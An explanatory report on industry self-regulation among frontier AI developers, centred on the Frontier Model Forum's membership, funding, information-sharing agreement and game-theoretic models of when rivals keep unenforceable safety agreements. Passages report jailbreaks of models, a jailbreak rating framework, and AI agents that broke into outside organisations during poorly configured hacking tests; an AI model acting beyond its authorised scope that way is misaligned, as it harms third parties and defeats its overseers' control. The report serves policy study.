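# Self-regulatory bodies among competing AI developers: when they hold together

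## What is a self-regulatory body, and what would make one stable?

A self-regulatory body is a non-profit that competing companies create and mainly fund to set, share or enforce practices among themselves. Securities brokers and chemical manufacturers have run such bodies for decades. In AI, the companies are the frontier developers, which build general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. All except xAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit founded in 2023. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a stricter body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

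One possible function of such a body is to standardise practice, so that a claim to have tested a model for dangerous capabilities means the same thing at two different companies. Another is to pass information about dangers from the company that found them to the others. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, all the forum's members signed an agreement to do this in March 2025. The agreement covers threats, capabilities of concern and weaknesses such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), and sharing under it is voluntary.

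The remaining function is to relay members' views to government. The FMF says in *Our mission* that it "does not engage in lobbying", but its executive director testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 on AI and the security of critical infrastructure (Meserole, 2026). In practice, relaying views is hard to separate from sharing information. In a May 2026 issue brief, the FMF describes developers briefing an agency, informally and by mutual agreement, on a new capability or on early results from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Such a briefing tells officials something they need to know, but it also lets the company frame it first.

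### Four forms, and the power behind each

How far a body can bind a member depends largely on what the member would lose by walking out.

A trade association has the least hold over its members. A company that leaves loses its seat and collective representation, but saves its fees. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is legally a trade association. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues, with a board of member representatives and income from member fees. Its entry conditions are stricter than its legal form suggests. Applicants must show that they have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. But this condition does not give the FMF the power to stop a particular release after a company joins.

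Companies follow the rules of a standards consortium because they need their products to be compatible. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which had 146 members by February 2026, develops open protocols for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A company that ignores a widely used protocol makes products that do not connect to anyone else's, so the standard needs little outside enforcement. Safety standards lack this advantage, because an untested model connects to other software just as well as one that passed a safety test.

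An information-sharing centre can exclude a member by withholding the information it distributes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* likens the FMF's work on model copying to cybersecurity, where firms regularly share data on attacks. The threat of exclusion is real if the information is valuable, but the other members can only cut off a company for sharing nothing if they notice that it had information to share.

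The strongest form is the self-regulatory organisation with delegated authority, where a statute gives a private body the power to make and enforce binding rules under a public agency's supervision. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most brokerages that deal with the public cannot stay in business if they leave FINRA. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) both report that the three companies behind SAFA have taken FINRA as their model. However, the plan The Information described involved no government oversight, so it would lack the part of the FINRA arrangement that makes leaving so hard.

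### Regulator, intermediary and target

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) divides regulation into three roles. The regulator (R) makes the rule. The target (T) is the party whose conduct the rule should change. The intermediary (I) is any actor that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the target. In the simplest case, the regulator influences the target through the intermediary (R → I → T). For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has too few inspectors to check all imported food, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who do the monitoring.

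A regulator brings in an intermediary for something the regulator lacks, which may be staff and access on the ground, expertise, independence, or legitimacy with the people affected. Independence from the regulated company matters most for monitoring, since people have little reason to believe a monitor that depends on the company it inspects. Intermediaries also tell the regulator where they find a rule ambiguous or hard to check, so that the regulator can revise it.

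When the targets create the intermediary, the companies that ought to be under observation choose the observer, decide what it may look at and pay for it. There may be no separate regulator. In Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, the trade association acts as regulator and its own members are the targets, so the companies are regulating themselves. The FMF is in a similar position because its members run its board and fund it through fees, although it has much less to enforce.

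Abbott and colleagues define capture as one regulatory actor dominating another so much that the second loses autonomy in doing its job. A body founded by the companies it regulates starts out dependent, so the question is whether it gains autonomy later, not whether it slowly loses it as in the usual picture of capture. It might gain some, because an association acts for the industry as a whole and so has a reason to restrain a member whose accident would cause trouble for everyone. It can also hire outside monitors. But the same analysis includes regulated parties that set up friendly associations, which respond to a regulator's wishes just enough to keep stricter regulation away.

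Expertise also gives the people who apply rules influence over them. Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic (2019), in *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries*, describe how auditors who certify fisheries for the Marine Stewardship Council, a private programme for sustainable fishing, learned so much from applying the rules that they came to influence their content. The knowledge gap is probably wider in frontier AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to policymakers on the assumptions that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. If both assumptions hold, a government has good reason to want a body like the FMF but only a limited ability to check what that body tells it.

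So far, "intermediary" has meant a body between government and industry. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) uses the word to describe the FMF as a third party through which rivals deal with one another. The difficulty of keeping such a body together starts with these rivals.

### Why rivals fail to do what all of them want

Suppose five developers of equal size each have a new model ready. Each would accept a 30-day safety test before release if the other four did the same, but a developer that waits alone loses a month of sales to the others.

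Some invented numbers make the difficulty exact. Each test lowers the chance of a serious accident, and because an accident at one company would bring distrust and new laws on all of them, each test is worth 2 units to every developer, including the one that runs it. Waiting costs 1 unit in postponed revenue. A developer that waits also loses 1.25 units of sales to each rival that does not. One developer's result is then as follows:

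| What the four rivals do | It tests for 30 days | It releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| All four test | 9 | 13 |
| Two test, two release at once | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| None tests | −4 | 0 |

Each developer ends up with 9 if all five test and 0 if none does. Yet in every row the developer gets 4 more units by releasing at once, so five companies that reason separately all end up with 0. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each believes it would do better by defecting. Felstead quotes a definition to that effect from Amanda Askell and colleagues, who applied it in 2019 to a "race to the bottom" on AI safety.

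Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing. The developer that scores 13 is the free rider, because it gets 8 units of safety from its rivals' tests, runs none of its own, and takes 5 units of their sales. An outsider is a developer that competes with the members but has not joined the body. It can free ride without breaking a promise, and the body has no authority over it. Not every outsider free rides, since some may test their models carefully for their own reasons, and a member can free ride by secretly skipping the test. A company can also be a member of one body and an outsider to another. Meta belongs to the FMF, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety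 Body By Early 2027* (2026).

An agreement can survive some outsiders. With one outsider, the four members that still test get 5.75 each, and with two, the remaining three get 2.5 each, which is more than the 0 that everyone gets when nobody tests. With three outsiders, the last two members get −0.75 each and would do better to stop testing. These results assume that the body can enforce the rule on its members, for instance with a fine of more than 4 units for early release. A FINRA-style body could impose such a fine, but a trade association would find it hard to collect from a company that can resign.

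How much of this carries over to real developers depends most on what a company gains from its own test. If catching its own faults were worth more than 6 units to a developer, it would wait the 30 days whatever its rivals did, without a self-regulatory body to make it. Felstead accepts that customer demand or the fear of costly regulation may create some profit motive to build safe AI, but expects fierce competition to distort the calculation. The table also covers only a single release. Companies that meet again at the next release can respond to a defection then, which may make cooperation worthwhile.

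### What stability means, and what would show it

In this report, a self-regulatory body is stable if its members stay, follow its rules even when that puts them at a disadvantage, and keep it from collapsing after a shock such as an accident or a rival's sudden lead. A body can meet some of these conditions and not others, so each needs its own evidence.

A membership list shows which companies have stayed, but renewals by companies that were free to leave are better evidence that members want to stay. FMF members commit to at least three years of financial support. In June 2026, Meserole named the same six members that the Forum had listed a year earlier, but a commitment that ran from the launch in July 2023 would still have had some weeks to go. The unchanged list is therefore mild evidence of satisfaction at best, and members' decisions once their terms expire will be more informative.

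Costly compliance is much harder to observe. Observing it requires a case in which a rule conflicted with a member's commercial interest and outsiders could see which the company followed, such as when it delayed a release or disclosed an embarrassing incident to its rivals. Even then, the company might have delayed the release anyway because the product was not ready. Comparison with similar non-members over the same months would help, as would checks by someone the member does not pay. A published safety framework (a developer's policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards) is evidence of what the company intends to do. A clean record is also ambiguous, because the body may not have looked for breaches. A penalty against a large member would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean that the breach had been discovered and that the other members were willing to act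 on it.

Testing the third part means comparing the body's membership, rules and income before and after a shock. Different shocks have different effects. A rival's lead increases the loss from waiting, so the 1.25 units in the example would rise. An accident may bring members closer together if they fear new laws, or may lead them to distance themselves from the company responsible. In either case, the body's continued existence is poor evidence of stability, because members can keep it going in name while they loosen its rules or move the serious work elsewhere.

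A body's long survival also proves little if its rules are easy to follow. Suppose the five developers had agreed only to publish a summary of whatever tests they already ran. Nobody would gain much by breaking that rule or leaving, so the body could last for decades without adding a day of testing. A body that held all five to the 30-day test for two years and then broke up would have done more for safety. The kinds of cooperation that Felstead lists differ just as widely in how much they require of developers, from exchanging evaluation methods to pausing development once a model breaches a safety threshold.

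Members of the Frontier Model Forum share signs that outsiders are training imitation models on their products' answers. This cooperation requires little sacrifice, since each member protects its own sales by taking part, so it is weak evidence about whether members would delay a release for one another's sake. A complete membership list may even be a sign of undemanding rules, because founders who want every rival to join can achieve that by requiring less of members.

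## What has the Frontier Model Forum done since 2023?

All four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023 still belonged to it almost three years later, and two more had joined. How strongly this suggests that the forum is stable depends on what it has required of its members.

### Four founders and two later members

Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, a joint announcement with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists four aims for the new body: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum no longer lists the fourth aim among its mandates. It now concentrates on severe risks to public safety and security, chiefly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

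The founders also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to help guide strategy. The FMF's current description of its governance includes an executive director, Chris Meserole, and an operating board of member representatives, but no advisory board. Such a board would have given people outside the member companies a standing role.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 20 May 2024, according to its *Updates*. The FMF has also loosened its definition of a frontier model. In 2023, a model had to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, would have excluded a developer that only matched its rivals. Now a model has to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer some months behind the leaders can still qualify.

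The latest full list of members is in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which named these six companies in June 2026. Later that year, the FMF published a framework for rating jailbreaks, with supporting quotations from five of the six companies, all but Meta. Meta may not have offered a quotation, so its absence is not evidence that it had left. Six is therefore the best available count of members as of 4 December 2026, although the last direct confirmation is six months old.

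Each member has one seat on the board. Most of the directors named in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work in policy, public affairs or responsible AI. OpenAI's director is its head of national security policy, and Anthropic's is its head of global affairs. People in these jobs can speak for a company, but they probably don't decide when it releases a model. If the board agreed to delay releases, its directors would have to persuade the colleagues who make that decision.

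The FMF's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Split evenly, the 2025 figure would be $500,000 per member, very little for companies of this size. Programmes accounted for 55% to 61% of spending in those years. Neither the annual report nor the governance page gives a staff count, but $3 million cannot pay for many people, let alone a team of inspectors to test every member's models before release.

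### Grants and publications

Larger sums have gone through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme for outside research that began in late 2023. The money came from the four founding companies and four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The annual report does not give the companies' share. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first. The FMF took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

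One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well an AI model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that created the test, has made it available to safety teams, regulators and academics. An outsider such as xAI can therefore benefit from it without having paid. This free riding is harmless, since everyone is safer if more developers run the test. Amazon and Meta are not on the fund's list of supporters either, though they pay fees to the FMF.

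The FMF itself has mostly produced documents. Its issue briefs cover subjects such as basic security practices and when a model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards. A March 2025 brief sorts biological safety test results into those a developer should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. Longer technical reports explain how to carry out a safety framework, including how to assess capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The FMF has also sent comments to US government agencies.

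These documents largely describe what members already do. The Frontier Model Forum calls its report on capability assessments "a snapshot of current practices", and *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) outlines current approaches that the Forum expects to change. Written descriptions let a company see how its rivals set thresholds and copy better methods, but a member cannot break a rule that only describes its own behaviour.

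The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) states that every member has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. This is the nearest thing to a compliance record, but it does not show that any member ran the assessments it had promised or held back a model that crossed a threshold. The Forum's annual report covers publications, grants and finances, but does not assess members' conduct.

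A formal standard could change this a little. Meserole told Congress about a draft from INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, on managing the risks unique to frontier AI. An outside auditor could check a company against a finished standard more easily than against a description of current practice, but someone would still have to require the audit.

### How the information-sharing agreement works

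The March 2025 agreement requires more from members than the publications do, because it involves telling competitors things they don't already know. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, staff spent about a year with members' experts and lawyers deciding what the agreement should cover and what legal protection it needed. They also tried a simpler arrangement, in which the FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on malicious use of its models.

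All six members then signed. Meserole calls the result a "voluntary side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the conditions of membership. It covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (corrupting the material on which a model trains).
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share the identity of an attacker or a sign that an attack is under way.
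- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with a biological weapon or acting autonomously.

If testers at Microsoft find a prompt that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models, the prompt falls into the first category, so the agreement permits Microsoft to share it but does not require it to. A shared prompt goes confidentially through the FMF's system and, under the agreement as announced, only to other members. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which the recipients may use it, all related to safety or security. For instance, Google could generate training examples from the prompt to close the same gap in its own model. Product planning is not on the list, so a company that learns of a rival's new capability is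 not supposed to use that information to catch up. A breach of that limit seems hard to detect, since an engineer cannot forget what a rival has shown to be possible.

In a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported that members had shared the information covered by the agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also planned a trial with companies outside the FMF, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working to expand sharing beyond its members, and reported that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

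Outsiders can check very little of this. Felstead observed in 2025 that very few details of how the sharing worked were public, and later updates have added the permitted uses but no figures. They do not state how many warnings members sent, which members sent them, how quickly they arrived, or what happens to a member that receives warnings but sends none. The full agreement is not public, as a forum comment on *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders cannot tell how it is enforced, if at all. Some of this secrecy is sensible because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but a yearly count of warnings by category would not help them.

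### Why a rival shares one danger and hides another

A developer that has found a danger has two reasons to tell its rivals. It avoids some harm itself if they fix the problem too (*b*), for example because an accident at any company would bring new laws on all of them. It may also get useful warnings in return (*r*). Against these stand the competitive advantage it gives up (*c*) and the cost of exposure (*e*), which includes embarrassment, lawsuits and leaks. Sharing pays when

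*b* + *r* > *c* + *e*.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the answer changes with the kind of danger.

| What the developer has found | *b* | *r* | *c* | *e* | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on every member's model | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Outsiders copying several members' models | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2 |
| A dangerous new capability in its own unreleased model | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
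| A break-in by its own AI agents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | −4 |

News of an unreleased capability shows rivals what is possible and perhaps when a launch is coming, so *c* is high. News of a break-in reveals fewer commercial secrets but exposes the company to blame. In the first two rows, sharing would benefit the developer even if it expected nothing back (*r* = 0). A body needs almost no power over its members to get them to share that kind of information, but it needs a good deal for the last two rows, where other people may most need the warning.

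The examples in the FMF's February update fit this pattern. They include vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols. None is an unreleased capability, even though capabilities of concern are one of the agreement's three categories. This is weak evidence, since the FMF may have had good reasons not to mention such a capability publicly.

Economists studied a similar problem when companies began to pool information about computer security. In *Sharing information on computer systems security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn start with firms that each buy protection until more is no longer worth the price. Once firms share what they learn, each spends less because the others provide some of its protection. Overall security can still improve, since every discovery protects more firms. But each firm would do better by using the others' discoveries and keeping its own to itself. If all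 of them do so, the sharing stops and they spend too little on security. The economists conclude that sharing needs some added incentive to deliver its benefits.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) are more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, sharing security information and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more to large firms and to firms whose products are close substitutes. The FMF's members are very large and sell similar assistants, so by this model they have more to gain from sharing than most companies.

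Both models assume that a firm suffers when its security is poor. That assumption holds less well for AI developers. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to attack a water utility, the utility and its customers bear most of the damage. The developer's loss depends on whether customers, courts or officials hold it responsible. Where they don't, it has less reason to look for jailbreaks or to tell other developers about them.

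The best-known body for sharing security information is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which the US financial industry set up in 1999. A bank that sees a new kind of attack can warn the others, anonymously if it wishes. Anonymity protects a bank among thousands of member institutions, but it protects one of six AI developers much less, because the details of a weakness may reveal whose model has it. Banks also mostly warn one another about criminals who attack all of them, as in the first two rows of the table, whereas an AI developer's most important warning may be about its own product.

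In its May 2026 brief, the FMF argues that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. It advises governments against rules under which sharing a warning would trigger a duty to report it, because it expects companies would then limit what they share. Uncertainty about competition law also makes companies more cautious, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on it.

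### What members did when they had something to tell

**Copying of members' models.** Meserole told Congress that when outsiders train a model on the answers of a member's model, the copy acquires the original's capabilities but not its safeguards. His testimony cites accounts of the problem that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published in February 2026. Hindustan Times reported that by April the three were sharing information about such copying through the FMF. *Frontier Model Forum*, an article on the risks of relying on AI suppliers, gives the same account, citing Bloomberg.

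This is the clearest case in which the FMF played a part, though the evidence comes from news reports and the FMF has not published what the companies shared with each other. Cooperation was also easy here because none of the companies had to admit a fault.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could test more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* reported weaknesses in both companies' models. On questions designed to provoke false answers, Anthropic's models declined to answer as often as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse.

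Felstead lists the exercise as an example of direct collaboration between laboratories, which he distinguishes from work through an intermediary like the FMF. He argues that direct relationships allow deeper exchanges and binding commitments. Two companies can arrange a test faster than six, but they can also stop whenever they like, and their arrangement leaves out the other four. The models were already on sale, so a bad result could embarrass a company but not delay a launch. Testing unreleased models, with the power to block their release, would have required a much greater commitment from both companies.

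In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found that they could use Fable 5, a model made by fellow Forum member Anthropic, to obtain information that could be useful in cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary and other officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). The government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for every customer.

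An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that officials called at 1 p.m. on a Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official instead described hours of talks that morning in which Anthropic refused to withdraw the model. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

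Jailbreaks in members' models come first on the FMF agreement's list, and both Amazon and Anthropic had signed the agreement. It is unclear whether Amazon also sent its finding through the FMF or told Anthropic directly. It is also uncertain whether Amazon went to the government on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security because it is a large cloud provider.

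Even so, the case shows a gap in the published terms, which limit what recipients may do with a warning but do not require the finder to tell the affected company first. The terms also did not keep the finding between the two companies. Anthropic lost two products after a fellow member spoke to the government, though sharing the finding may have been right for the public if the danger was serious.

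The companies had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was, a problem the FMF later helped to address. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale developed with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives trusted security specialists access to its models' cyber capabilities. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score zero now that every scanner detects it.

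Later in 2026, the FMF released its own version, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It uses four very similar measures, each scored from zero to three, and combines them into a rating from low to critical. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware called the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the second. Amazon's vice-president for security said his company had contributed, and Anthropic's head of public affairs thanked the experts at member companies who had produced it. Within months of the shutdown, both companies supported a common method for settling the kind of question that had divided them.

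That is the best evidence so far that the FMF can survive a dispute between members. The framework is still modest. Comments on it are open until 21 December 2026. The FMF is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it advises against relying on the scores for now. A high rating would not require anyone to report a jailbreak, fix it or withdraw a model.

**Break-ins by AI agents.** In July 2026, members faced the situation in the last row of the table. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked a few days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as reports by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had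 broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The public may therefore have learned of the first of these breaches up to four months after it happened.

In both cases, the public learned what had happened from the companies, the victim and outside investigators. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic also warned the other members through the FMF, whose channel is confidential, so a warning may have left no public trace. A warning would have been valuable because any developer that runs similar tests could make the same mistake.

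The FMF's categories leave some doubt about whether its information-sharing channel covers break-ins. An agent's ability to act autonomously counts as a capability of concern, but the May 2026 brief treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate activities. Under the brief, reports go to public authorities, and the developer's own staff mainly handle the response. Hugging Face, the company under attack, was not a member in any case, so under the agreement as announced it could not have received a warning through the channel.

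## When will rivals keep a safety agreement that nobody can enforce?

The published terms of the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement did not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to warn other members about the break-ins by their agents. Even if they had, the Forum had no way to fine a member for keeping quiet. A member would have spoken up only if it expected to do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two situations in which a company would weigh that choice very differently.

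### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects can get a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both end up worse off than if they had both kept silent. The five developers deciding whether to run a 30-day test were in the same position, because each gained 4 units by releasing immediately, whatever its rivals did.

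In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a developer prefers to comply as long as its rival does. The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares catches nothing.

The invented numbers below show one developer's result in each game when it has a single, equally strong rival.

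| What happens | Symbol | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival complies | *T* | 5 | 2 |
| Both comply | *R* | 3 | 3 |
| Both cheat | *P* | 1 | 1 |
| It complies and the rival cheats | *S* | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in *T*, the payoff for cheating on a rival that complies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that is certain its rival will comply still gains 2 units by cheating, so better information does not help. A self-regulatory body has to punish cheating, or at least make sure that it has consequences later. In the assurance game, a developer loses 1 unit by cheating on a rival that complies, perhaps because an accident with its own model would hurt it more than a month's extra sales would help, so nobody needs to punish cheating. But a developer that doubts its rival will comply will cheat too,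 to avoid ending up with 0, so the body has to supply trustworthy information about what the rival is doing.

A developer can't trust a rival's promise to comply. Even in the assurance game, a developer that cheats gets 2 units if its rival complies and only 1 if its rival cheats too, so a developer has a reason to promise compliance whether or not it intends to comply. Independent inspection would be more convincing.

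How much trust is enough? Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, answer this with a simple inequality. (All three worked at OpenAI at the time.) If *p* is the probability that the rival complies, a developer should comply when

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*.

With the numbers above, this holds in the assurance game when *p* is above 50%, and never holds in the prisoner's dilemma. If complying alone meant losing 3 units instead of getting 0, *p* would have to be above 80% in the assurance game.

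Each term represents one of the five factors that, according to Askell and colleagues, make cooperation more likely: more trust (*p*), a larger benefit when everyone complies (*R*), a smaller loss from complying alone (*S*), a smaller gain from cheating alone (*T*), and a worse result when everyone cheats (*P*). The factors affect one another. When two developers are nearly tied, each has more to gain by cheating and knows that the other does too, so they trust each other less.

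Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader. If that were true of frontier AI, a developer would lose little by waiting, and an agreement would need little enforcement. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider a worst case rather than a realistic picture.

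### How quickly must the others find out?

Frontier developers compete again at every release, so a developer that cheats now may pay for it later. Suppose that two developers in the prisoner's dilemma agree to test their models every quarter. Each complies until it learns that the other has cheated, and then stops complying for good. Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to next quarter's result compared with this quarter's. Complying every quarter is then worth

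*R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *d*).

A cheat gets *T* each quarter until the other developer finds out, and *P* each quarter after that. If finding out takes *L* quarters (the detection lag), cheating is worth

[(1 − *d*ᴸ)*T* + *d*ᴸ*P*] / (1 − *d*),

where *d*ᴸ means *d* multiplied by itself *L* times. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is what a developer gains each quarter by cheating undetected. The bottom is how far its results fall once the other developer responds. With a lag of one quarter, the left side is *d*. A longer lag makes the left side smaller because the punishment comes later.

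With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the fraction is 0.5. Suppose a developer values a result next quarter at 97% of the same result today, and thinks there is only an 80% chance that the race will still be open by then. Its *d* is 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.776, and complying is worth 13.4 units in total.

| Detection lag | Lowest *d* at which complying pays | Value of cheating when *d* = 0.776 | Does the agreement hold? |
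|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.50 | 8.5 | Yes |
| 2 quarters | 0.71 | 11.6 | Yes |
| 3 quarters | 0.79 | 14.0 | No |
| 4 quarters | 0.84 | 15.8 | No |

The break-even lag is about 2.7 quarters, or eight months. The public learned of the earliest break-in by Anthropic's models up to four months after it happened, which would be soon enough in this example. But that break-in was an accident, and the company chose to disclose it. A developer that skipped a test on purpose would try to hide it, so the lag could be much longer.

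The example assumes that the two developers are equally strong, that the payoffs stay the same every quarter, and that each developer always finds out eventually if the other stops complying. It also assumes that the threat to stop complying in response is believable, which it is, because once both have stopped, a developer that went back to testing alone would get 0 instead of 1. Finally, it assumes that nobody knows which quarter will be the last. If both developers knew, neither would have a reason to comply in that quarter, since no punishment could follow. Expecting this, neither would comply in the quarter before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier quarter.

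An agreement is much harder to sustain if the race may end soon. In the example, the race lasts five quarters on average. If it never ended, *d* would be 0.97, and the agreement would survive a detection lag of 22 quarters, or five and a half years. In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered the case for a definite finish line speculative and thought companies might compete for the lead indefinitely. They also warned that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. Two companies with the same products and rivals could therefore disagree about whether an agreement is worth keeping, only because one expects a decisive breakthrough next year.

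Askell and colleagues note that repeated dealings can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. Suppose a developer can either comply until it discovers a breach or cheat from the start. If a breach takes one quarter to discover, complying is the better choice when the developer sees at least a 17% chance that its rival is doing the same. If discovery takes two quarters, that chance must be at least 49%, because the developer might comply alone for half a year before finding out. If it takes three, complying is not the better choice even when the developer is certain that its rival is doing the same. Faster inspection makes punishment more effective and reduces the trust members need at the start.

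### When cheating helps to win the race

So far, a cheat has gained only some extra sales each quarter. Suppose now that the race ends with a prize worth 40 units, such as control of a market. When both developers comply or both cheat, each has an even chance of winning. A developer that cheats alone has a 75% chance. Since there is a 20% chance that the race ends in any given quarter, cheating brings an extra 0.2 × 0.25 × 40 = 2 units a quarter, and *T* rises from 5 to 7. (The even chance of the prize adds the same amount to *T*, *R* and *P*, so it cancels out.)

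The fraction then becomes (7 − 3) / (7 − 1) = 0.67. With a detection lag of two quarters, *d*² is only 0.60, so an agreement that held without the prize now fails. It would still hold with a lag of one quarter.

Cheating is harder to deter when the lead it creates lasts after the other developer finds out. If the developer that cheated keeps the customers it won, or has used its new model to speed up research on the next one, it will get more than *P* after the other developer stops complying. If it still gets 3 units a quarter, as much as it would have got by complying, no detection lag is short enough to deter it. Members would have to discover the cheating before it created a lasting advantage.

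### When an honest member looks guilty

Members may also struggle to tell a breach from bad luck. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter model this problem for cartels, groups of companies that agree to limit output and keep prices high. Each company in the model sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold more than its share, or that demand was weak. Whenever the price falls below a certain level, all the members return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, even though nobody has cheated. If they let low prices pass, members would start cheating and blame weak demand.

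The equivalent for AI developers might be a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. Its developer may have skipped the agreed test, or run it properly and missed the problem.

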